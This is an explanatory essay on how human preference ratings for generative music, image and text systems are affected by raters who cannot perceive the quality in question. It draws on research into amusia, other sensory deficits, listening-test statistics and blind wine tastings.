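# Rating subjective quality when some human raters lack the relevant perceptual capacity

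## How quality ratings work and why raters differ

Developers of AI systems that make music, images or prose usually cannot calculate how good the output is, so they ask people to judge it. Raters listen to songs, look at pictures or read stories and record which they find better. Developers use these answers to compare systems and to train them. This method assumes that raters can perceive what they are rating, but some cannot, because they have a sensory deficit or lack the training, and their answers look like everyone else's.

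Suppose a music generator produces two songs from one prompt. In song A, the voice is 50 cents flat against the accompaniment (half the step between neighbouring piano keys), but the production is full and clear. Song B is in tune but sounds thin. A hundred people hear both, and 60 choose song A.

Many of them may not have heard that the voice was flat. In *The mistuning perception test*, Larrouy-Maestri, Harrison and Müllensiefen (2019) played 333 people two versions of each of several pop excerpts, one with the vocal line shifted by 10 to 100 cents, and asked which version was out of tune. Guessing gives 50%. Average success rose almost linearly with the size of the shift, from 51.2% to 81.5%. A listener's threshold is the shift at which they score about midway between guessing and near-perfect. In a second group of 66 listeners, the median threshold was 55 cents and 95% of thresholds lay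 between 36 and 83 cents, a range that includes Song A's fault.

### Scores and choices

One way to rate songs is to have people score each one. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) describes the common version, in which people vote from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and the average of the votes for an item is its mean opinion score. For example, five votes of 4, three of 3 and two of 5 give a score of 3.9. Pieper and Voran state the assumption behind this average, which is that each item has a true quality and the mean of many votes converges on it. For that to happen, the harshness of some raters has to cancel out the generosity of others. More votes reduce the random error in the mean, whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes. They don't reduce a bias that raters share, such as the bias that arises when all of them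 miss the same fault.

*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) describes several speech-rating procedures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. Raters may score how far a clip falls short of a reference, or compare two clips on a seven-point scale. In another procedure, they rate the voice, the background and the overall quality separately. Separate ratings like these would suit song A, since a rater could score the tuning low and the production high. With a single overall score, each rater has to decide individually how much tuning counts.

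Different people also give different scores to the same quality, and one person's scoring may change within days. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, give this as their reason for training a music-scoring model on pairwise preferences instead, because raters who only pick the better of two songs don't need a common scale.

The choice of scale still affects what raters can report. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, which has no midpoint, so raters must favor one side. A rater who hears no difference can report that only on the five-point scale, and many would not report it even there. *Can You Trust Your Ears?*, a paper for the Audio Engineering Society, re-examined published blind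 listening tests from a 15-year span. In every test that allowed the analysis, it found listeners strongly disposed to report differences between two identical recordings.

### From votes to a trained model

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score r and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

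Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so votes can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If song A gets 60 votes out of 100 against song B, A's score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This lead is the winning rate expressed on a different scale, so very different audiences can produce it. For example, 60 people might be sure that A is better and 40 equally sure that B is. Or 20 people might firmly prefer A while the other 80 hear no difference in quality and guess, giving each song 40 votes.

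Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses such votes to change the generator:

1. The developer draws pairs of outputs from a generator that already works and collects a vote on each pair. For MusicRL, an early system of this kind for music, the developers gathered about 300,000 pairwise preferences, according to Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*.
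2. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each output a score r. Training penalises it by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the rater actually made. If it has song A ahead by 1 and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31.
3. The generator makes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the generator towards whatever scores well. A further term in the objective charges the generator for straying far from its starting point, because a generator that strays may find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

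In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters, using whatever it learned from them, so no person needs to listen. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,500 pairs, and it picks the human favourite in 70.9% of pairs held back from training. When they optimised the outputs of one music generator against it, the scores rose, but the music drifted away from a reference collection and matched its text prompts less well. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the generator on the votes themselves, but this doesn't correct flaws in the votes. Either approach pushes the generator towards songs like song A, whatever the 60 people meant by choosing it.

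### Four reasons for the same vote

One of the 60 raters might have congenital amusia, a lifelong impairment of fine pitch perception without hearing loss that affects a small minority of people. Both singers would sound in tune to her, so she would judge the songs by their production, which she can hear, and prefer song A.

Another has normal hearing and no musical training. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues estimated thresholds of about 65 cents for someone with little training and about 43 for someone with a lot, so many untrained listeners would miss a shift of 50 cents, but few trained ones would. (Training may not be the whole cause, since people with good ears are presumably more likely to take up music.) But lack of training is much milder than amusia. In *Layman versus Professional Musician* (Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues, 2015), 18 untrained listeners, all screened for amusia,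 rated 166 amateur performances of "Happy Birthday" for pitch accuracy. Errors measured by computer explained 66.5% of the variation in their scores, against 81% for 18 experts. The experts marked singers down for sliding into a different key as well as for missing intervals, but only missed intervals clearly affected the untrained listeners' scores. The untrained listeners could therefore hear bad singing, but they varied more from one to the next and seem to have counted fewer kinds of fault.

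A third voter's choice reflects taste. This voter is a record producer who hears that the voice is flat but likes it, or minds it less than a thin mix. Another voter, on the fortieth pair of the evening, wasn't paying attention and clicked the left-hand button while looking at a phone.

The data file records the same thing for all of them: A over B.

Published lists of why raters disagree do not cover the woman with amusia well. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes into the data, the task and the annotator, and its examples of annotator causes are demographics, preferences and errors. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) comes closer with a category of "impossibility", for items that do not contain enough information to settle the answer. But Song A contains enough information, and this rater cannot extract it. Her vote is not an "error" in that paper's sense either, because she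 followed her instructions.

The causes of disagreement need different remedies. Retraining, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists as a remedy for error, could help the untrained rater but not the one with amusia. Removing the producer would discard a real preference. The rater who was looking at a phone shows what *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls random disagreement, which comes from temporary inattention or fatigue. Enough votes from other people will dilute it. Amusia and taste are lasting, and they shift a rater's scores in the same direction each time.

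### Discrimination, preference and reliability

A single vote combines three separate facts about a rater: whether she can tell two items apart (discrimination), which one she likes better (preference), and whether she would answer the same way again (reliability).

Jepsen and Jensen tested discrimination and preference separately, on software that removes noise from speech. They tested discrimination with the triangle test, a standard method from food science, in which the listener hears three clips, two of them identical, and names the odd one out. In the preference trials, the listener heard two clips and said which was better for everyday listening, with "no preference" as an option. The 92 listeners, none with a known hearing impairment, identified the odd clip in 70% of the triangle trials and stated a preference in 68% of the preference trials.

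Those two percentages are similar, but the first includes lucky guesses. If listeners who hear no difference still guess right a third of the time, 70% correct means that listeners heard the difference in about 55% of trials (0.55 plus a third of 0.45 is 0.70). By this estimate, people stated preferences more often than they could tell the clips apart. The comparison is rough. Holding three clips in memory is harder than comparing two, so the triangle test probably understates how often people notice a difference within a pair. Listeners also rarely heard the same pair in both tests, so it is unclear from the data whether the people who stated a preference were the ones who could hear a difference.

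Listeners could tell the output of one system, MambAttention, from clean recordings more often than chance would predict, yet on average they liked the two equally. Some may have heard the difference and not cared, but opposite preferences can also cancel out in an average.

Repeating the question catches some bad raters but misses others. A rater who always picked the louder clip would be perfectly consistent, but his answers would not measure tuning. A milder preference for loudness is common. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played listeners pairs of speech clips that differed only in volume. Listeners preferred the clip that was 6 decibels louder 61% of the time, counting ties as half. That figure rests on only 12 pairs, but it fits with older observations. Nousaine (2000), in *Less Is “More”*, discusses evidence that untrained listeners often take more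 of anything in audio for better. All five AI models that Huo and colleagues tested as raters on pairs also favoured the louder clip, at 58% on average.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the general point about written answers. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be highly consistent about the wrong quality, and no consistency check will expose the misreading. For the four people who chose song A, one would expect roughly this:

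| Why the rater chose song A | Can pick out the mistuned version | Chooses A again a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Amusia | No better than chance | Yes, as long as production decides it |
| No training | Sometimes | Usually |
| Taste | Yes | Yes |
| Inattention | Yes, when listening | About half the time |

A developer who dropped unreliable raters would lose the phone-watcher and keep the woman with amusia. Dropping raters can also change the results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

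### What agreement figures measure

Reliability, as used here, is how consistently one rater answers on two occasions. Studies more often report agreement between raters. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two people gave the same answer. This figure needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who choose between songs by flipping coins will agree on about half of the pairs. If each independently picks the more polished song nine times in ten, they will agree on about 82% of the pairs, even if neither can hear pitch.

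The usual measure for scores is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In a listening test, the variance of interest is the spread between songs, and the rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. When the two parts are equal, the value is 0.5, which is poor. People often treat values above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent.

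Different versions of the intraclass correlation can give different values for the same ratings. Suppose one rater gives three songs 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their percentage agreement is zero. The "consistency" version of the correlation is a perfect 1, since both raters put the songs in the same order with the same gaps. The "absolute agreement" version is 0.67 because it also penalizes the one-point difference between the raters. Both versions also depend on how much the songs differ in quality. If all the songs are about equally good, the value will be low however carefully people listen.

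Low agreement does not show that raters were careless. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric, and got intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists' scores differed systematically, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each described a coherent clinical philosophy that explained their scores. One put safety first, for instance, while another cared more about keeping the patient engaged. The average of their scores may match none of the three philosophies.

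High agreement can make ratings look better than they are. For example, ten listeners with amusia who all attended to the production could score a set of songs almost identically, which would produce an excellent intraclass correlation.

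## What laboratory tests show about people who cannot hear, taste or see a difference

Congenital amusia is a well-studied case of people rating something they cannot fully perceive. Researchers have measured what amusic listeners can hear and asked them which sounds they like. These listeners have no general cognitive deficit, but they have trouble recognising familiar tunes without the words and often miss wrong notes that are obvious to other people.

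Graves, Pralus and colleagues (2021) compared the smallest pitch differences that 12 amusic adults and 11 matched controls could detect in *Consonance perception in congenital amusia*. The controls could detect a difference of 0.2 semitones (20 cents) on average. The amusic adults needed about 2.1 semitones (210 cents), though they varied a lot. The singer in song A is 50 cents flat, which is easily enough for the controls to notice, but not for the average amusic listener.

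How severe amusia appears depends on the task. In *Affective evaluation of simultaneous tone combinations in congenital amusia*, Marin, Thompson and colleagues (2015) found that 13 amusic listeners detected a change in pitch about as well as controls did (at 0.19 of a semitone, against 0.16). But to tell a rise from a fall, the amusic listeners needed a change of 0.84 of a semitone, against 0.17 for controls. Some amusic people may therefore hear that a note has changed pitch without hearing whether it rose or fell, which is little help in judging whether a singer is in tune.

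People can have amusia despite taking music lessons. *The Nature and Nurture of Congenital Amusia* (Pfeifer and Hamann, 2018) describes fraternal twin sisters who grew up together and both took flute lessons from age 8 to 12. Only one is amusic. She scored 20 on a 30-item test with out-of-key notes, while her sister scored 27. A single pair of twins can't settle the cause, but amusia also runs in families. Data from nine families suggest that siblings of amusic people are about 11 times as likely to have it as the general population.

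### Tests, cut-offs and prevalence

The usual estimate that 4% of people are tone-deaf comes from the Distorted Tunes Test. In 1980 Kalmus and Fry reported playing 604 adults 26 well-known tunes, 17 of them with wrong notes. They counted anyone who missed at least three of the 17 as tone-deaf, which was 4.2% of the sample. *On the Prevalence of Congenital Amusia* (Henry and McAuley, 2010) explains that Kalmus and Fry chose this cutoff by eye after comparing a BBC listening panel, in which nobody missed more than two, with people who called themselves tone-deaf. Between 2000 and 2010 at least 20 papers repeated the 4% figure, and 16 of them cited Kalmus and Fry's study.

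Most researchers now test for amusia with the Montreal Battery of Evaluation of Amusia, a set of six tests described in Pfeifer and Hamann's *Revising the diagnosis of congenital amusia with the Montreal Battery of Evaluation* (2015). In four of the tests, the listener hears 30 pairs of short melodies and says whether the two in each pair are the same. Half of the pairs differ. Depending on the test, the difference is a note outside the key, a note that changes the melody's contour, a wrong interval or a changed rhythm. Each of these tests also includes one pair with a blatant difference, to catch people who aren't paying attention. The fifth test asks whether a piece is a march or a waltz, and the sixth asks whether a melody has come up before.

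Researchers usually count people as amusic if their average score is more than two standard deviations below the mean of a reference group. Henry and McAuley point out that this rule largely determines in advance what share of people will be counted as amusic. If scores follow a normal distribution, 2.28% of people will fall below the line whatever the test measures. The published scores have a longer tail at the low end, which raises the figure to 3.2%, and a slightly longer tail would raise it to 4%.

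Other choices of test and cut-off give very different figures:

| Test and rule | Share of people who count as amusic |
|---|---|
| Distorted Tunes Test, at least 3 of 17 missed (604 adults) | 4.2% |
| Montreal Battery, average score, original reference group (160 people) | Just under 2% |
| Montreal Battery, original cut-offs, later study | 18% |
| Same later study, cut-offs based on its own controls | 3–5% |
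| Online test, failure on any one of three parts (1,100 people) | 11.6% |
| Three tests and a questionnaire (about 20,000 people) | 1.5% |

The last row comes from Peretz and Vuvan (2017), who did not rely on volunteers who thought they were tone-deaf. Their estimate is the best available because it uses a very large sample and more than one test, but it still depends on a cut-off. The online test behind the 11.6% figure asks people to spot a mistuned, out-of-key or off-beat note in a melody. About 19% of the people whom the Montreal Battery classed as amusic would have passed this online test.

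Raw scores have another weakness, which affects any test of raters. Someone who says "different" only when certain will score badly without having bad ears. Signal detection theory separates caution from perception with the measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of changed melodies that the listener calls different, F is the share of unchanged melodies that the listener calls different, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose two people each get 21 of 30 right on the out-of-key test, a score in the amusic range (22 or less). The first catches 7 of the 15 changes and raises one false alarm, for a d′ of 1.42. The second catches 11 and raises five false alarms, for a d′ of 1.05. The first person hears the changes better despite having the same score. An analysis that Pfeifer and Hamann cite estimated the possible misclassification from raw scores at 33%.

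If 1.5% to 4% of people have amusia, a panel of 100 will include one to four of them. Even if all four chose song A, removing them would only change the vote from 60–40 to 56–40. The mistuning test showed that many more listeners would miss a 50-cent error without being amusic. Amusia is therefore more useful as a clear example of a perceptual deficit than as an explanation of how most panels go wrong.

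People's own opinions are a poor guide to who has amusia. About 17% of students call themselves tone-deaf, according to Berkowska and Dalla Bella's *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance* (2009), and Stewart (2006) gives 15% for the general population. If amusia affected 4% of people, only about one in four of those who call themselves tone-deaf would be right, even if every amusic person were among them. If it affected 1.5%, only about one in ten would be.

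The mismatch arises largely because people use "tone-deaf" to mean that they sing badly. They also tend to underestimate how well they sing. Berkowska and Dalla Bella cite a survey in which almost 60% of 1,000 students said they couldn't imitate a melody accurately, while tests find poor singing in perhaps 10–15% of people. Wrongly calling oneself tone-deaf is common enough that Wise, Sloboda and Peretz treat it as a subject in its own right in *Progress in Understanding ‘Tone Deafness’*.

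### Which chords sound pleasant

We can't predict what someone will do when asked which sound is nicer just from knowing that they can't hear small pitch differences. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with consonant chords, which most Western listeners find pleasant, and dissonant chords, which they find harsh.

The two main acoustic explanations for the difference are beating and harmonicity. Beating occurs when two tones have nearly the same frequency. They interfere, and their combined loudness rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. Middle C (262 Hz) and the C sharp above it (277 Hz) beat about 15 times a second, which sounds rough. Harmonicity is how closely the overtones of the notes fit a single series. A note at 200 Hz has overtones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, and a note at 300 Hz has overtones at 600, 900 and 1,200 Hz. All of these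 are multiples of 100 Hz, so the two notes together resemble one rich note. The overtones of a dissonant pair fit a single series less closely.

McDermott, Lehr and Oxenham (2010), in *Individual Differences Reveal the Basis of Consonance*, used differences between ordinary listeners to separate the two explanations, and the results favoured harmonicity. Cousineau, McDermott and Peretz (2012), in *The basis of musical consonance as revealed by congenital amusia*, tried the same approach with amusic listeners. Amusic and control listeners rated the pleasantness of two- and three-note chords, sung or played on a saxophone. They also rated synthetic sounds that isolated beating or harmonicity. RISC's *Congenital amusia produces abnormal perception of dissonance despite normal perception of beating* (2012), an abstract for a January 2012 seminar, appears to describe the same experiment and gives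 the rating scale as nine steps.

The controls preferred consonant chords to dissonant ones, harmonic tones to inharmonic ones, and sounds without beats to sounds with them. The amusic listeners rated dissonant chords as no less pleasant than consonant ones. They also had no preference for harmonic tones, and a separate discrimination test showed that this was because they couldn't tell them from inharmonic ones. Their discrimination of beating and their preference for sounds without it were both normal.

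Ball (2012), in *Why dissonance strikes a wrong chord in the brain*, reports that the amusic listeners' ratings varied enormously from person to person and from test to test, and that the differences between chords disappeared only when the ratings were averaged. An amusic listener has little to judge an isolated chord by, so her answers change. A repeat test would therefore reveal her inability to hear the difference, though it would not with songs A and B.

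The control group is a weak point of the experiment. Sandra Trehub, an auditory psychologist, told Ball that the controls' ratings did not show the usual strong preference for octaves and fifths and dislike of the tritone (an interval of six semitones). McDermott conceded that hearing loss might have affected the ratings somewhat, because the controls had to match the amusic group in age.

### Does amusia remove one part of the judgment or all of it?

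Two later studies complicate the face-value reading of Cousineau and colleagues' result, which is that amusia removes one part of the judgment and leaves another intact.

Marin and colleagues had their 13 amusic listeners and 13 controls rate 48 two-note chords, covering every interval from one semitone to an octave above four different lower notes. Listeners heard one set in piano sound and another as pure sine tones. This time the amusic listeners did show some preference for consonance, more clearly with the piano. The researchers then checked which acoustic properties predicted the ratings. In simplified form, the model is

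pleasantness = a + b × roughness + c × harmonicity

Both properties predicted pleasantness for the controls, but only roughness, the sensation that fast beating produces, predicted it for the amusic listeners. They could therefore form a fairly ordinary preference from the part of the sound they could hear. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review, treats the conflict with the 2012 result as unresolved.

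Graves and colleagues questioned whether amusic listeners perceive beating normally. They played 12 amusic listeners and 11 controls three tones at a time, one of which differed from the other two, and adjusted the size of the difference to find each person's threshold. The amusic group's thresholds were worse by about 0.9 standard deviations for harmonicity and about 1.2 for beating. The 2012 experiment probably showed no impairment in the perception of beating because its beats were very strong. They were equivalent to a sound fading completely in and out, which someone with moderately impaired perception would still hear.

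In the same paper's second experiment, with 19 amusic listeners and 21 controls, the researchers set the harmonicity difference above the thresholds of 82% of controls and 42% of amusic listeners, so some amusic listeners could hear a difference that some controls could not. The researchers also recorded brain activity while participants watched a silent film and ignored the sounds. The automatic response to a changed sound was about as large overall in both groups, but it was stronger for harmonicity in controls and for beating in amusic listeners. A review by Tillmann (2023) also notes that some studies have found implicit pitch processing to be spared in amusia. The brain may process information about a sound that the listener cannot use in a deliberate judgment.

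Amusia seems to greatly reduce the influence of one part of a listener's judgment and to weaken at least one other, but the judgment still seems to depend on properties of the sound. So the woman with amusia who chose song A was not guessing, and her vote is usable evidence about the production.

People without amusia show a milder form of the same trade-off. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* discusses experiments in which harmonicity affected musically sophisticated listeners' ratings more than other listeners' ratings, while roughness affected both groups about equally. It is unclear whether training causes this difference.

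A broader hearing deficit can instead make ratings lower and flatter. In *Pleasantness Ratings of Musical Dyads in Cochlear Implant Users*, people with cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve electrically) rated two-note chords 2.86 on average, compared with 3.46 for people with no known hearing loss, and they used less of the scale. Ratings this flat lower every item's mean opinion score by a similar amount and do little to separate good items from bad.

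People who show no preference may still hear the difference. The Tsimane', an Amazonian people with little exposure to Western music, can hear harmonicity but do not prefer it, according to the same review that discusses the conflict over amusia. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have challenged how far this finding generalises. But if the finding is right, a Tsimane' listener and an amusic listener could both rate harmonic and inharmonic tones as equally pleasant, and only a discrimination test would show that one of them hears the difference.

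### Beat deafness and musical anhedonia

People with beat deafness perceive pitch normally but have trouble with rhythm or with finding the beat. In their survey of the Montreal Battery, Pfeifer and Hamann mention one paper with a single case and another with three. The condition may be more common than those numbers suggest, since only two of the battery's six tests concern timing.

Mixed cases are more common. Pfeifer and Hamann estimate that about half of people with congenital amusia also have a rhythm deficit. Others keep a good sense of the beat, and the review *Congenital amusia* mentions a few who sing in choirs or play in amateur bands. Phillips-Silver and colleagues found beat perception in people with pitch deafness, according to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers suggested that in some musical cultures nobody would notice that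 these people had a problem.

This makes "amusic" a poor label for deciding what someone can rate. In one early study of 11 amusic people, all had very low averages across the six tests of the Montreal Battery, yet none failed all six and some failed only two. A developer who wants someone to judge whether the drums are in time needs that person's rhythm score, which can differ from their average.

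Unlike people with amusia, people with musical anhedonia perceive music normally but get little or no pleasure from it, though they enjoy other things. Estimates usually put the condition at a few per cent of the population. It can look like amusia, because many amusic people don't care for music either. Trehub told Ball that most are indifferent to it or dislike it, but Peretz replied that a few listen to music a lot, so people with poor pitch perception can still enjoy music.

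Which of these listeners can give a reliable rating depends on the question. An amusic listener can't reliably say which singer is in tune, but a beat-deaf or anhedonic listener can. The amusic listener can truthfully say which song she enjoys more, but her answer isn't evidence about the tuning.

The anhedonic listener is harder to classify. He can discriminate, since he would pass any discrimination test, but he may have no enjoyment to compare when asked which song he enjoys more. If he has to choose, he will either guess or pick the song he thinks other people like. A "no preference" option would let him answer honestly, and his answer would fairly represent one kind of listener.

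### Taste, smell and colour

Deficits in other senses can be much more common than amusia and even more specific. The standard example in taste research is the bitter compound PROP (6-n-propylthiouracil). Roughly a quarter to a third of people of European descent taste it weakly or not at all, mostly because of variation in one taste-receptor gene, and the proportion differs widely between populations. People with this deficit can still taste sugar, salt and many other bitter substances. Cabbage, broccoli and related vegetables contain chemically similar compounds, so the same vegetable may taste different to two people rating it.

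People with specific anosmia can't detect one particular odour but otherwise have a normal sense of smell. A well-known example involves androstenone, a steroid that gives some pork an unpleasant smell. Estimates of how many people can't smell it range from a few per cent to about half because, as with amusia, the result depends on the test, including the concentration used. Some people who can't smell it at first become able to after repeated exposure. Among those who can smell it, some compare it to urine and others find it sweet or floral.

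Red–green colour blindness affects about 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent, while amusia affects 1–4% of people. Most people with red–green colour blindness have a milder form, in which one of the eye's three types of colour receptor responds to the wrong part of the spectrum. They confuse some reds and greens, especially dark or pale ones, but see others well. They might not notice that an image generator had given a face a greenish tint, but could still judge the composition, the lighting and whether a hand had five fingers.

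All of these deficits leave most of the sense working, so a person can reach adulthood without knowing that other people see or taste something they don't.

### From isolated chords to whole songs

The amusia experiments are small. The groups above had 11 to 21 members, and a more recent study, *Atypical Change Detection in Sound Sequences*, analysed 11 amusic people and 11 controls. With 12 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the group averages are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Such studies will detect large deficits, but they could easily miss a moderate impairment and report the ability as "normal". *The neuroscience of music perception* (Domingues, Domingues and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises research on amusic brains because most studies are small and replication in larger groups is limited.

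The sounds in these tests also differ greatly from music. Marin and colleagues' chords lasted 1.5 seconds, and Graves and colleagues' tones lasted half a second. McDermott told Ball that responses to isolated chords were "obviously not the whole story", and Trehub said that in a piece of music the so-called dissonant intervals don't sound dissonant, but create tension and the expectation that something will follow. Diana Deutsch, another music psychologist, pointed out that rock bands add roughness on purpose and their audiences love it. A listener who dislikes a rough chord in the laboratory may therefore like the same chord in a song, whether or not she has amusia.

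Results also depend on which question raters are asked. In *Cultural familiarity and musical expertise impact the pleasantness of consonance/dissonance*, Lahdelma and Eerola (2020) found that familiarity and expertise changed how pleasant people found chords but not how tense they found them. A result about pleasantness may not carry over to overall quality, which developers usually ask about.

Marin and colleagues review two older studies that used music closer to whole songs. Ayotte and colleagues (2002) played accompanied melodies in consonant versions and in dissonant versions with shifted pitch. Amusic listeners rated the consonant versions as more pleasant, but by a much smaller margin than controls. Gosselin and colleagues (2015) asked amusic listeners about the emotions in altered musical clips, and their answers depended mostly on tempo and timbre. Both results suggest that amusic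 listeners rely on whatever they can hear in real music, as one would expect from the chord results. We can't tell from either study how much weight they would give to flat singing in a fully arranged song.

A clear deficit on a laboratory taste test also might change someone's rating of a whole dish a lot or hardly at all. A test strip soaked in PROP shows whether someone can taste PROP, but in a meal, salt, fat and sugar can mask bitterness, and people learn to like bitter things such as coffee. Studies of whether PROP tasters like different foods from nontasters have had mixed results.

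## What blind tastings show about trained and untrained tasters

Wine is a useful next case after test strips and isolated chords because people in a blind tasting judge a whole product without knowing what it is. The main comparison is between trained and untrained tasters whose senses are, as far as anyone knows, normal.

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings that the food and wine critic Robin Goldstein held in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before any discussion, each taster answered the question "Overall, how do you find the wine?" with Bad, Okay, Good or Great, which the researchers coded as 1 to 4.

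About 12% of the volunteers, or roughly 60 people, had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. The researchers fitted a separate line for each group:

Untrained: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

Trained: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

The logarithm makes a doubling in price count the same at $5 as at $50. A tenfold increase in price adds 2.3 to ln(price), which lowers an untrained taster's predicted rating by 0.11 and raises a trained taster's by 0.21. On a 100-point scale, those changes are a drop of about four points and a rise of about seven.

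The evidence that the two slopes differ is fairly strong (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters like expensive wine better is weaker (p = 0.095). Goldstein and colleagues reported indications of a "positive" relationship for trained tasters in the abstract of their April 2008 working paper. They changed this to "non-negative" in the journal version, although the estimates were the same.

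Price and training together explain only 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so both effects are tiny compared with the differences between individual ratings. Most of the wines were also cheap. With the top and bottom tenths of the price range left out, the remaining 4,817 ratings covered only wines from $6 to $15. The slopes kept their signs and became steeper, but the price above which trained tasters give the higher rating fell from $25.70 to about $12. The direction of the gap therefore looks more reliable than its size, and the tenfold comparison depends heavily on a few expensive bottles.

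If none of the untrained tasters could tell the wines apart, their ratings would be unrelated to price and the slope would be about zero. The negative slope suggests that some of them could taste what distinguishes expensive wines and liked it less. Alternatively, the expensive wines may more often have been of a type that untrained people dislike, since the sample mixed red, white, rosé and sparkling wines and the regression did not adjust for type.

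### Is price a fair stand-in for quality?

Price answers a shopper's question well. Someone without training who pays more for a wine should not expect to enjoy it more, at least if they don't know the price. (If they do know it, they may well enjoy it more. Goldstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people got more pleasure from the same wine when they believed it was expensive.)

Price is a worse measure of whether tasters are right because it reflects scarcity and reputation as well as quality. Critics can also influence it. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that ratings by Robert Parker, a famous American critic, raised the price of Bordeaux. If wine courses teach people to value what critics value, trained tasters will rate expensive wines more highly whether or not those wines are better in any other sense. Testing song raters by whether they prefer songs with larger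 recording budgets would have the same flaw.

Blind tasting also has critics. *Blind Tasting* (2010), a letter to the journal that published the study, calls it almost a cliché that famous, expensive wines do poorly in blind tastings. That might mean the wines are overpriced, or that a few sips in a line-up are a poor way to judge a wine meant for a long dinner.

Asking people to identify the more expensive wine also doesn't establish what they can taste, because they may notice an obvious difference between two wines without knowing which costs more. Asterisk's *Is Wine Fake?* quotes a report of a 2011 test by the psychologist Richard Wiseman, in which 578 people correctly distinguished wines under £5 from wines over £10 only 53% of the time for whites and 47% for reds, about the same as guessing.

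### The triangle test

Roman Weil, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago, ran three experiments that tested discrimination before asking about preference or descriptions. He used the triangle test, as Jepsen and Jensen did with speech clips, so each taster had to pick the odd one out of three unlabelled glasses.

People who can't taste a difference will still pick the right glass a third of the time. Let d be the share of tasters who can tell the wines apart and c the share who answer correctly. The discriminators are all correct, and so are a third of the others:

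c = d + (1 − d)/3

Multiplying by 3 gives 3c = 1 + 2d, so

d = (3c − 1)/2

If 50% of tasters answer correctly, d is (1.5 − 1)/2, or 25%. The other 25% who answered correctly were lucky.

According to *The Reserve* (Wright, 2013), which reproduces part of Weil's account, most of the tasters were business students, alumni and their companions. They were experienced and enthusiastic wine drinkers but not experts. In the first experiment, the two wines differed only in vintage, and Parker had rated one vintage "excellent" or better and the other between "average" and "appalling". In the second, the wines were a producer's regular bottling and its reserve, which winemakers make from their best grapes and sell for more. In the third, described in *Debunking Critics' Wine Words* (Weil, 2007), Weil chose pairs of wines that one critic had described in different words and asked tasters to match each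 description to its wine.

| Difference between the wines | Correct (c) | Can tell them apart (d) | Of those correct, share who preferred the "better" wine or matched the description | The same share if every discriminator did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage | 41% | 11.5% | About half | 64% |
| Regular or reserve | 40% | 10% | About half | 62.5% |
| Critic's description | About 50% | 25% | 51% | 75% |

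The standard summary of these results, that even people who could distinguish the wines were about as likely to prefer the cheaper one, needs care because correct picks include lucky guesses. In the reserve experiment, 40 of every 100 tasters picked the right glass, but by the formula only 10 of those 40 could taste the difference. The other 30 were guessing, so their preferences should split evenly. If all 10 discriminators had preferred the reserve, the group would have favoured it by 25 to 15, which is the 62.5% in the table.

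About 340 of the 855 tasters were correct, enough for a result of 62.5% to differ clearly from an even split. But if only 70% of the discriminators preferred the reserve, the figure would be 55%, which is within the margin of error. Weil's data therefore count against a strong common preference for the reserve but do not rule out a modest one.

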